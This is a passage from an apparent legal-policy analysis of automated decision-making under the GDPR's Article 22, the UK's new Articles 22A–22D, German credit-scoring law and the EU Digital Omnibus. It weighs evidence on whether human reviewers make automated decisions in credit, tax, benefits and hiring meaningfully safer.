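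Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled on 21 October 2026 on four cases in which the claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated their scores. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, reports that the company had already sent them tables showing the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months, the types of data it had used and the default risk associated with each type. The higher regional court in Dresden had ordered it to disclose more. The BGH partly set aside the Dresden judgments and sent the cases back.

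The lawsuits gave each side something, according to Hubrig's (2026) critical commentary, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*. People can demand a deeper explanation of the calculation only if a score noticeably affected a contract. But if SCHUFA sends a score and the company refuses the contract soon afterwards, courts will presume that the score was the reason. This presumption, which Hubrig calls the "lightning and thunder" rule, spares applicants from having to produce internal bank documents that they could never obtain.

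The presumption will sometimes be wrong, since a bank may receive a low score but refuse the loan because the applicant has just lost their job. SCHUFA would then have to rebut the presumption even though it, like the applicant, doesn't have the bank's files. This still seems the fairer arrangement, because SCHUFA, unlike an applicant, can require banks by contract to keep and share these records. The rule may do less for people who get a loan on worse terms. Hubrig describes it only for refusals, although the Wiesbaden court had found that scores normally influence a loan's terms as well as whether the lender grants it.

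Hubrig's main objection is that people can examine the calculation only after they have suffered a disadvantage, which turns a right to information into a means of limiting damage. The objection is reasonable, but it is partly an objection to the influence view itself, because on that view a score creates no duties until it has influenced something.

### How strong the reliance must be

The CJEU described in several ways how heavily a decision-maker must rely on a score, but it never gave a percentage. Its strongest evidence was that banks almost always refused applicants with low scores, and such evidence is harder to interpret than it looks.

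Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, of which 200 have scores below its usual minimum. It refuses 196 (98%) of those 200 and 40 (5%) of the other 800, so the score appears to matter a great deal. A second bank also refuses 98% of low scorers, but it refuses 95% of everyone else, so the score almost certainly doesn't decide most of its cases. A court that looked only at low scorers would treat the two banks alike.

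Even the first bank may not be following the score. Its staff may have read 196 sets of payslips and concluded that none of these applicants could afford the repayments. The score made the difference only if the same application would have succeeded with a better one. A bank could check this by having staff assess a sample of applications before they see the scores, but an outsider with only the refusal figures could not. The same problem arises with the careful recruiter who agrees with the tool 98% of the time. High agreement is good evidence of influence if the reviewer had little time or information, but much weaker evidence if the reviewer reached a view independently.

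A threshold of "almost all" also encourages evasion. If the first bank approved 30 of its 200 low scorers, its refusal rate for that group would fall to 85%, and it might argue that it no longer drew strongly on the score. The other 170 applicants would be no better off. Supporters of the influence view can reply that courts often apply imprecise standards, and that a judge would see through such a change. They could also adopt a presumption, like the European Data Protection Supervisor's proposal that deployers treat heavy reliance as automation. But a presumption only determines what happens when the evidence is unclear, and somebody still has to decide how much reliance counts as heavy.

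### What a score's producer can know

A credit agency may not know how its customers use its scores. Genicot points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it as its only criterion, but not when another bank considers it alongside other information. The agency has to know in advance which case applies, because the GDPR requires it to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data. Employers and insurance companies also receive credit scores, and their practices may be quite different from a bank's.

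Contracts could solve part of the problem. An agency could require its customers to report how often they refuse people with low scores, and could audit a few of them each year. But it could instead ask them for a written promise not to rely too heavily on the score. A bank might keep that promise by having an employee glance at each refusal. Nominal review would then matter again, which this view was supposed to prevent.

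Genicot suggests one answer would be to treat every credit agency score as a decision. This would give agencies certainty, and applicants would not have to argue about whether a bank relied on the score. It would also abandon influence as the test, since the duties would apply even to a score that a bank ignored.

Germany's parliament has moved some way in this direction. A first bill, from February 2024, lapsed (Blasek, 2025). The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), passed on 17 April 2026, replaces section 31 with a new section 37a, which took effect on 20 November. Section 37a lifts the prohibition in Article 22 for scores that predict a person's behaviour for a decision about a contract with them, and for credit agencies' estimates of whether people can and will pay. It covers both producing and using a score, which addresses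 the Wiesbaden court's doubt about the old rule.

The permission comes with conditions. Nobody may score children in this way, or calculate these scores from health or other sensitive data, age, sex, names, addresses, social media data, or payments into or out of bank accounts. On request, the producer must disclose the data and criteria behind a score, the weights of the most influential criteria, what the score means, and who received it. People can also contest a decision based on a score, give their side, and have a human decide.

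These duties depend on what the score is for, and a person does not have to show that a particular bank relied on it. As the law is worded, someone can ask for the main weights before any bank has turned them down. For scores under the new rules, this appears to remove much of the restriction the BGH imposed a month earlier in a case about information SCHUFA had provided in 2023.

Industry groups doubt that the law will provide the intended certainty. Bitkom (2026), an association of digital companies, objected to the draft's complete ban on address and account data, saying it would endanger established methods of preventing fraud. The credit agency CRIF, in *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024), thought that parts of the earlier bill violated EU law. The SCHUFA judgment gives such doubts some support, because the CJEU held that national laws on automated decisions may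 not settle in advance how to balance companies' and individuals' interests. A complete ban on one type of data might do that, and courts have had little time to consider the question.

The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) sets out the legislators' reply. The governing Christian Democrats argued that the new rules give more certainty, especially to banks. According to the report, the rules will affect only about a dozen companies and cost them an estimated €346,000 a year in total. But this estimate covers only the handling of requests and challenges, so it does not address Bitkom's concern about fraud or the possibility that scores will become less accurate without the banned data. The legislators have the stronger argument on the main complaint about the SCHUFA judgment, that a producer cannot know its own duties. A company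 knows whether it produces scores for decisions about contracts, even if it doesn't know what each customer will do with them.

### When the output selects people for investigation

A bank that refuses a loan because of a score has decided the application. Many public authorities, by contrast, use software only to choose whom to investigate. The output determines who has to answer questions, and an official then judges what the answers prove.

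The SyRI judgment of 2020, on the Dutch system for flagging possible fraudsters, supports extending the influence view to investigations. The court considered a SyRI risk report itself a significant effect, even if the person turned out to have done nothing wrong. This support is limited because the court did not decide whether Article 22 applied.

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) addressed Article 22 in its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). The state secretary responsible for taxation had asked about software that selects income tax returns for manual checking. The AP gave a legal opinion on the system as the government described it and did not investigate how it worked in practice.

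Citing the SCHUFA judgment, the AP treats a computer system's choice as a decision if it has consequences for an individual. Selecting a tax return is therefore a decision, and so is not selecting it. Software that marks 1% of applications as risky has also profiled the other 99% as low risk. This definition excludes very little, so the main question is whether the consequences are significant.

The AP does not regard an ordinary, foreseeable check as significant, even if it takes up some of the taxpayer's time. It takes the same view of a higher chance that the tax authority will find an error, because a person who then pays the correct tax only pays what everyone in that position owes. But a higher chance of serious consequences can be significant, as can effects that last for years, recur or spread to other authorities. The home visits and delays that can follow the Home Office's red rating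 for suspected sham marriages would be hard to describe as an ordinary check.

### When the Dutch regulator requires a specific law

The AP allows authorities to use software to select people without a specific law if they meet five conditions. They must assess and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, and check periodically whether discrimination has occurred. The selection may have consequences only after meaningful human review, and it must not automatically have other significant effects. The person selected must be able to learn about the selection, normally by the time the authority announces its final decision.

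| What follows from the selection | The AP's position |
|---|---|
| An official who understands the selection rule considers whether to ask questions or gather information | Meaningful review is enough |
| The computer in effect decides on a home visit, and the official does not know how the rule works | The authority needs a specific law |
| The system automatically stores the result for other uses or shares it with other bodies | The authority needs a specific law with safeguards, because this is likely to have significant effects before anyone has reviewed the case |
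| One selection leads to further selections and full checks in later years | The authority should change or drop the rule; it needs a specific law if it considers a significant effect necessary |

In the AP's account, the human's position differs slightly from that in the previous view. The computer has already made a decision by selecting the return, and the official intervenes before that decision has consequences. The official must be able to judge whether the selection was right in that particular case. If the software selects a return because first-time homeowners often make mistakes, the official has to check whether this homeowner made one. This check removes the risk that a generalisation about a group will count against an individual, and the resulting tax assessment then falls outside Article 22.

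Tax returns that the software does not select for checking receive a fully automated assessment. Dutch law generally permits public authorities to automate decisions that do not rest on profiling, and the AP concludes that these assessments qualify. Profiling determines that nobody checks the return, but the amount of tax is based on the taxpayer's own figures and information from banks and employers. The AP considers the safeguards in general administrative law sufficient for these assessments.

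This separation between selection and assessment works well for one taxpayer in one year, but less well for groups. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 taxpayers, 10% of whom have made an error. If the authority randomly checks 20% of the first group and 2% of the second, and finds every error in the returns it checks, it will correct 200 returns in the first group and 20 in the second. Nobody pays more than they owe, but members of the first group pay for ten times as many of their mistakes. An analyst who counted only the corrections might also conclude that the first group was less honest and recommend checking it even more.

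The AP accepts that a structurally and substantially higher chance of corrections and investigations can become a significant effect once it is serious enough, but gives no figure for that threshold. To measure how serious the effect is, the tax authority would have to compare groups over several years and check some returns that its software classified as safe.

The AP is stricter about selection rules that nobody can properly examine, such as the weights in a neural network. An authority may not use such a rule if it would deprive people of an effective way to challenge their selection in court. Citing SyRI, the AP adds that the duty to give reasons also covers risk selection for checks that an authority starts on its own initiative. It allows a more abstract explanation where details would undermine the fight against fraud, but the legislature has to provide for that exception. In the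 AP's opinion, the Dutch provision that gives authorities a general power to restrict people's rights is invalid under EU law.

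## The view that automation is acceptable if people can contest it

On the third main view, an employer may let software reject applicants if each applicant learns of the decision, can object to it and can have a person reconsider it. A person reviews a rejection only when the applicant objects. If 35 of 700 automatically rejected applicants object, a recruiter who spends four minutes on each application needs a little over two hours, compared with about 47 hours to read all 700. No one reads the other 665 applications. Supporters can accept this if the tool is good and those applicants knew they could object.

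The UK adopted a version of this view in February 2026. Critics regard the European Commission's proposed new wording for the EU's rule as a step in the same direction.

### The case for letting machines decide

The argument starts with the people machines would replace. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) compared decisions by American immigration judges. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Differences between the cases can hardly explain such a wide gap, so the result must have depended heavily on which judge an applicant got. Employers are not obviously better. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs. Those with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than equivalent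 ones with Black-sounding names.

An employer can look for this fault more easily in software than in its staff, because it can score 10,000 applications twice, with only the names changed, and count how many scores differ. A recruiter who saw both versions would notice the test. This advantage helps only if somebody runs the test, and applicants can't. Consistency also makes some errors worse, because a faulty tool bought by 200 employers can reject the same person 200 times, whereas a prejudiced recruiter harms the applicants in one pile.

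Waiting for a human decision is harmful too. Suppose a benefits office has 6,000 claims and enough staff to decide 100 each working day. The last claimant waits about 12 weeks. If software could immediately approve 4,000 straightforward claims, staff would finish the other 2,000 in four weeks. This is a strong argument for automating approvals, as Norway's immigration directorate does with some residence applications. The argument is weaker for refusals, because a claimant who is wrongly refused immediately may then spend months on an appeal.

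### The New York bail study and its critics

The best-known evidence that a machine could outperform human deciders comes from bail hearings. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there decided whether to release each defendant before trial, and by law they could consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk from the defendant's age, record and current charge.

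The researchers could not simply compare the algorithm's predictions with what happened, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Instead, they relied on the fact that some judges release more people than others, although chance largely determines which judge hears a case. They took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail, starting with the riskiest, until its release rate matched that of a stricter judge. They knew how everyone in this group had behaved, so they could check whether the algorithm chose better than the stricter judge had.

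In a simulation that included estimates for defendants whom judges had jailed, the algorithm could either reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear. The researchers also found that a version of the algorithm could achieve gains while jailing a smaller share of Black and Hispanic defendants.

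These results come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides alone, which no court tried. Later work on the same city qualifies them. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) allowed that judges may have good information that the records lack, and still found that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk and that replacing their decisions where such mistakes occurred would improve on current practice. This supports automating some decisions more than it supports automating all of them.

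In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) compared Black and white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct before trial. They found that a sophisticated algorithm recommended releasing the white defendants more often, even though its training data did not include race. An algorithm can therefore reduce the number of Black defendants in jail and still treat them worse than comparable white defendants.

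In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) object more broadly that automation changes the decision itself, because software gives more weight to whatever an organisation can count. Bail was unusually easy to study in this respect because New York law specified one outcome and the court recorded whether it happened. An employer wants many things from the people it hires, some of which it never measures, and it doesn't learn how the applicants it rejected would have performed. The bail study is good evidence that human judgement can be worse than people assume, but it doesn't establish that a score of 41 out of 100 is better than a recruiter's opinion.

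### From a right to a human to a right to a good decision

Huq (2020) argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that the law should not give people a general right to a human decision-maker. The article considers four possible reasons for such a right: humans might decide more accurately across a population, individuals have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, a machine's decision might not be properly reasoned or tailored to the person, and machine decisions might harm other people. Huq finds none of these sufficient, but accepts that the technical limits of prediction make machines unsuitable for some decisions.

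Huq's argument is most persuasive on accuracy and reasons. Accuracy varies from task to task, so it can't support a right that covers all of them. The reasons people give for a decision may also have little to do with why they made it. Huq has more difficulty with the argument from respect, which does not depend on error rates.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" rather than a human one. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people it assigns a 30% risk turn out to have the predicted outcome. Huq uses the term more broadly, to include attention to due process, privacy and discrimination. This remedy mostly concerns the system's quality. A calibrated tool can still be wrong about a particular applicant, and an audit of the tool would not give that applicant an interview.

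Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge a decision in addition to controls on the system. They point out that a law may set out detailed steps and deadlines for a challenge or only a general standard, and that it may guarantee only a procedure or also define what makes a decision wrong. The second difference matters most to a rejected applicant. If the law doesn't specify when a score of 41 is an unacceptable reason for rejection, the employer can hear the challenge and reject the applicant again.

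### What UK law has allowed since February 2026

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. For most significant automated decisions, an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions in the old article. It must still have the usual lawful basis for using personal data, and it must provide the safeguards.

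Article 22A puts the test of meaningful human involvement into law and requires anyone applying it to consider how far the organisation reached the decision through profiling. This requirement partly reflects the view that influence is what counts, but profiling is only a factor in the test, not a separate test.

Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity, religion or trade union membership. An organisation may not take a significant decision by software alone if the decision relies even partly on such data, unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data behind the decision. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there is a substantial public interest in using the sensitive data. An organisation also may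 not take a significant decision by software alone if it relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis that covers purposes such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people.

The hypothetical employer with 1,000 applications could now lawfully send automatic rejections to everyone who scores below 60. It would have to be careful with CVs, however, because one applicant may mention a year off for cancer treatment and another may mention work as a union representative. If the tool scores the whole text, these facts could affect the score without the employer intending it, and the stricter rule might then apply.

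For any significant automated decision, Article 22C requires four safeguards. The organisation must:

- give the person information about the decision;
- let them make representations about it;
- let them obtain human intervention;
- let them contest it.

The article sets no deadline for answering objections or providing human review. An employer that answers objections after filling the post may technically have offered a human review, but the applicant gains little from it. The separate duties to let people contest a decision and to provide human intervention also imply that the reviewer must consider the objection, not merely confirm the software's decision.

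Article 22D allows the responsible minister to make regulations stating which kinds of cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. The minister can also specify which effects count as significant, and can add to the act's four safeguards but not remove any of them. Both houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. This power could settle difficult cases, such as the default that stands unless a recruiter writes reasons. It could also weaken the system considerably. If a minister declared that an employee's brief check counts as meaningful involvement in some type of case, everyone in those cases would lose all four safeguards, even if the employee never changed a result.

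### What counts as an explanation

It is hard to contest a rejection by software without knowing the reason for it. The EU's Court of Justice considered how much explanation a person can demand in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. She asked for the logic behind the assessment, and Dun & Bradstreet resisted, citing trade secrets.

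The court held that the GDPR gives people a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. A company can't meet this duty by providing a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because most people could not use either. The court suggested it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have changed the result. For the applicant who scored 41, this might mean learning that two more years of experience would have raised the score to 63.

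The court connected this right to the safeguards in Article 22, because people need to understand a decision to express a view on it and contest it. But such an explanation can help someone more with their next application than with a challenge. An applicant who learns that they lacked two years of experience knows what to change, but not whether the employer was right to value experience so highly or whether the tool treated everyone alike.

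Companies can still invoke trade secrets, but they cannot decide for themselves whether that justifies withholding information. They must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. National law may not contain a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. UK courts can take account of the judgment but don't have to follow it, because it came after Brexit.

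The EU's AI Act goes further in one respect. Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers most uses the act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need only be made "on the basis of" the system's output, so a recruiter who weighed a score before rejecting an applicant would also have to explain the decision.

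Article 26(11) of the act adds a duty to inform people that a high-risk system makes decisions about them or assists in making them. This duty will apply later than lawmakers planned. The European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on 7 May 2026 to give it a fixed starting date (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*), and the Parliament voted on the wider package on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The new deadlines have been in force since July, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). Their effect is less certain on the right to an explanation in Article 86, which covers only systems that the act lists as high-risk. If people can claim explanations before deployers have to tell them about the system, few will know to ask.

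### When the tool only advised

Suppose two people apply for jobs with different EU employers and both score 41. If one is rejected automatically and the other is rejected by a recruiter who saw the score, they have different rights.

| What the applicant wants | The tool decided | The tool only advised |
|---|---|---|
| The score and other personal data | Available on request | Available on request |
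| An explanation of how the tool used the data | The GDPR guarantees one | The GDPR does not clearly guarantee one; Article 86 provides for an explanation of the tool's role |
| A person to reconsider the case | Guaranteed if the employer relies on contract or consent | Only if the employer offers an appeal or another law requires one |
| A way to contest the result | Guaranteed on the same terms | Ordinary remedies, such as a discrimination claim or a request to correct wrong data |

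The difference makes sense if a recruiter has carefully considered an application, because a right to human reconsideration would then give the applicant a second opinion, which the law does not generally promise to people rejected without software. That reasoning fails if the recruiter barely looked at the application. The applicant has then had no proper human decision and has no guaranteed way to get one except by proving that the recruiter's involvement was not meaningful, whereas an applicant rejected by the software alone can simply ask for one.

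The gap is wider in the UK, which has no equivalent of Article 86. If a recruiter there uses an applicant's score only as advice, the applicant can ask for a copy of the data but has no specific right to learn how the score affected the decision.

Many people experienced this gap in 2020, when England's school exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The regulator Ofqual used a statistical model to adjust teachers' predicted grades, and when A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers' assessments. The ICO reported at the time Ofqual's position that no automated decision-making had taken place, because teachers and exam board staff were involved. On that account, students had no right under Article 22 to contest their grades. The government abandoned the adjusted grades on 17 August, after protests. Students who had lost university places got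 their teachers' grades back because so many were affected at once, and a single student with the same complaint would probably have failed.

Contestability does not require different rights for automated decisions and decision aids. Lawmakers who believe that people should be able to challenge important decisions could grant the same right whether software made the decision or advised the person who did. This would cost more, because every rejected applicant whose file contained a score could ask for a review. But organisations would no longer gain anything by adding a reviewer who does nothing.

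### The dispute over Article 22 in the EU

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Its new version of Article 22 would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applies.

Campaigners objected to the change. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), published by the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, concluded that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier. The Commission said its aim was legal certainty.

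The words "permission" and "prohibition" make the change sound larger than it is, because the two versions logically allow the same decisions. "You may not do this unless A, B or C" means the same as "you may do this only if A, B or C". The Commission's version would also settle the old argument about whether individuals must invoke Article 22 before it protects them, because it restricts organisations directly and doesn't mention a right. Critics can still reasonably worry that courts, which tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, might read the conditions of a permission more broadly. A person may also find it harder to complain about a breach of their rights if the article no longer gives them one.

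The change to the contract exception seems more important. Under the Working Party's guidance, an organisation cannot use the exception where a less intrusive method would work. The Commission would let an organisation use it even if a human could take the decision. The employer with 1,000 applications would then have a better case for automatic rejections.

National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, did not accept the new structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop that structure. In April, the country chairing the negotiations presented a text that kept "the prohibition with limited exemptions", as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) puts it. The text of 21 May, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again gives people "the right not to be subject to" solely automated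 decisions, and keeps the existing safeguards and the tighter limits on sensitive data.

But both spring texts retain the Commission's position on contracts in a recital. The May version explains that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could take it. If several automated solutions are equally effective, the organisation should choose the least intrusive. Because this compares automated tools only with each other, an employer would not have to show that a recruiter was unable to do the job. The retained position would probably affect more applicants than the wording the governments rejected, which had attracted the most criticism.

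Supporters of deregulation have the opposite complaint. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argues that the Council is trimming the law while expanding its recitals, which gives more power to the regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. The criticism is of the whole package, but it fits Article 22 fairly well. A recital guides interpretation but, unlike an article, isn't binding, and a regulator that dislikes automated hiring could still conclude that a particular use was not "necessary".

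The governments agreed their negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The prohibition in Article 22 probably survived. The draft mandate of 22 June (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) lists late changes, and Article 22 is not among them. White's summary of the October agreement, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22 either. Both sources are weaker evidence than the mandate's own wording, and a summary might well omit an article that governments had decided to leave mostly alone.

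The European Parliament has not settled its position. Its two lead committees published a joint draft in June that largely keeps safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Other members have since proposed more than 1,500 amendments. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that the two politicians in charge disagree deeply. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants "a real deregulation agenda". The Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and only then can it begin negotiations with the Council. The current Article 22 applies until those negotiations finish.

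### Whether people find out, object and succeed

The Omnibus could also make it harder for people to find out what software has done. Drivers used their right to access their data in disputes with Uber. The Commission proposed to let companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting personal data, which might include a driver's request for evidence in a dismissal case. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the package weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

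The Council's May text is narrower, because the company would have to demonstrate an abusive intention. But its examples of abuse include using the right of access to adversely affect a court procedure, and a company already in a dispute with a worker could try to describe an ordinary search for evidence that way. A legal system that relies on people to contest decisions needs a strong right of access, so this part of the Omnibus may matter more to the third view than the wording of Article 22.

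People can't use a right to appeal if they don't learn of the decision in time, as happened to some people in Michigan. In 2013 the state introduced MiDAS, a system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits that could issue findings without human review. People could respond to an accusation and appeal. But the agency sent many notices to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked, and some people discovered the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that a later state review found errors in 85% of the 40,195 findings the software had made alone and 44% of another 22,589 made with some human involvement. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so human involvement may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the appeal process failed to catch most of the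 errors while the system was running. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

People who do learn of a decision often don't contest it. Some of the best figures come from American health insurance, although they cover refusals by both people and software. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that patients appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims and that insurers upheld 56% of the refusals appealed. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) covers private insurance for older and disabled Americans. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals appealed.

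A second review can therefore change results very often, but the high success rate is only partly reassuring. At the Medicare Advantage rates, 1,000 refusals lead to 117 appeals, of which about 96 succeed. The people who appeal probably have stronger cases than the other 883. But if only a quarter of those 883 would also have succeeded, about 220 people, more than twice as many as the appeals helped, went without treatment that the insurer would have authorised on appeal.

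A low number of objections is therefore poor evidence that a tool works well. A rejected job applicant has even less reason to object than a patient, because the employer may fill the post first and applying elsewhere may be a better use of the applicant's time. An employer could check its tool by having a recruiter reconsider a random sample of uncontested rejections without seeing the scores. If the recruiter would have interviewed 10 of 50 such applicants, the employer could expect the same to be true of about 130 of the 665 who never complained. Neither the four UK safeguards nor those in Article 22 expressly require this kind of check.

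## The view that a human reviewer should not reduce the duties

Under each of the laws described so far, an employer owes a rejected applicant less if a recruiter took a meaningful part in the decision. Supporters of the fourth main view object that an employer's duties should depend on what a tool is for and what people stand to lose. On this view, an employer that buys a tool to score job applicants should have to test, document and monitor it, whether a score of 41 is a note in the file or triggers an automatic rejection.

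The argument requires only that human review often fails and that outsiders cannot easily tell when it has. If a recruiter's presence removes half of an employer's duties but the recruiter catches few of the tool's mistakes, applicants lose protection and gain very little. The employer also has a reason to pay for a reviewer, whose presence is easy to demonstrate, before paying to improve the tool.

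### Green's objections to human oversight

Green (2021) makes a detailed case for this view in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 policies that call for such oversight. Some, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, restrict decisions made by software alone. Others accept a tool on the understanding that officials keep the discretion to ignore it. The most demanding require meaningful human input, for example from officials who understand the tool and can overrule it.

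Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies expect. In experiments, people have often accepted an algorithm's bad advice and rejected its good advice. If that is typical, the authority to overrule a tool is of little use even under the most demanding policies, because officials can't reliably tell when the tool is wrong.

The second objection is that oversight policies legitimise poor tools. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 benefit claimants for fraud, and 300 of them are innocent. Few agencies would openly let such a tool stop payments by itself. But an agency can answer its critics by promising that an official will check every case. People then debate how to supervise the tool rather than whether to use it. If the officials clear 100 of the 300, the agency still penalises 200 innocent people, using a tool it might never have adopted without the promise.

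This objection depends on the first, as Green recognises. If the officials cleared 290 of the 300, the promise would be fairly good. The strength of the argument therefore varies with the tool and the people checking it, so it supports testing human review more than ignoring it.

Green proposes such a test as part of a shift from human oversight to "institutional oversight". The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm in the decision at all and provide empirical evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the tool only with approval.

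An agency could gather the evidence from old cases. Suppose it has 500 cases in which it knows the right answer, and the tool gets 450 right and 50 wrong. Officials review all 500 recommendations and correct 10 of the 50 mistakes, but they wrongly overrule 27 of the 450 correct results, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 67. The agency could not detect this problem from the officials' job descriptions, their training records or their override rate of 7.4%, which might even look like a healthy sign of independence.

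The agency should also check how many errors its officials make without the tool, because comparing the tool with and without a reviewer doesn't show whether either improves on current practice. If officials make 80 errors in the same 500 cases, the tool with a reviewer is worse than the tool alone but better than current practice.

Such tests work best where a case has a right answer, as many benefit eligibility cases do. They are much harder to run in hiring, where employers have no right answer for the people they reject. Green's second stage is also hard to apply to private companies, which don't answer to voters. A regulator or a works council could take the public's place, but neither would have the same authority to decide whether a tool should exist.

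### Who takes the blame

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) explains why lawmakers so often respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a person. It calls this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists engineers once made of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker who worries that software ignores context might add an official who can consider it, assuming that the combination will have the strengths of both. But the official now sees the case through the software's output and may have to keep up with its pace. In a passage quoted by the EDPS, the paper warns that such a system can combine "the worst of both worlds", in which slow people hold up the software while its speed and rigidity make it harder for them to decide well.

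They want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system, and to say what the person is there to do. A human might correct errors, take responsibility, protect people's dignity, or slow a process down. These jobs need different people. A recruiter whose job is to catch a tool's errors needs time, training and the full application, while one who is there to give applicants a hearing mainly needs patience and the authority to act on what they say. If a law requires only "a human", an employer can't tell which of these recruiters to hire.

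Taking responsibility is the most troubling of these jobs. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Much of the discussion afterwards concerned the pilots' errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and then returned control to them in an emergency.

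Green describes a case in Detroit in which frontline staff took the blame. Police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to shop security footage. The police chief blamed poor detective work. He also said that the software alone would misidentify people about 96% of the time. The department would probably not have adopted such a tool unless it expected detectives to catch nearly all of the mistakes. The detectives did make errors, but the department had also chosen a process that worked only if they made almost none. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, the department agreed not to arrest people on the basis of facial recognition results alone.

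Fear of blame can also make reviewers worse at their work. The EDPS points out that operators may hesitate to override a recommendation because they could face consequences if it later proves correct. A caseworker can blame the tool for a mistake made by following it, but not for one made by overruling it.

These cases support putting the main duties on the organisation, because it chooses the tool, the workload and the threshold. If a manager gives a recruiter an hour to check 700 rejections, the manager is mostly responsible for what the recruiter misses. This doesn't excuse a recruiter who has plenty of time and ignores an obvious mistake.

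### How the AI Act classifies tools that only assist

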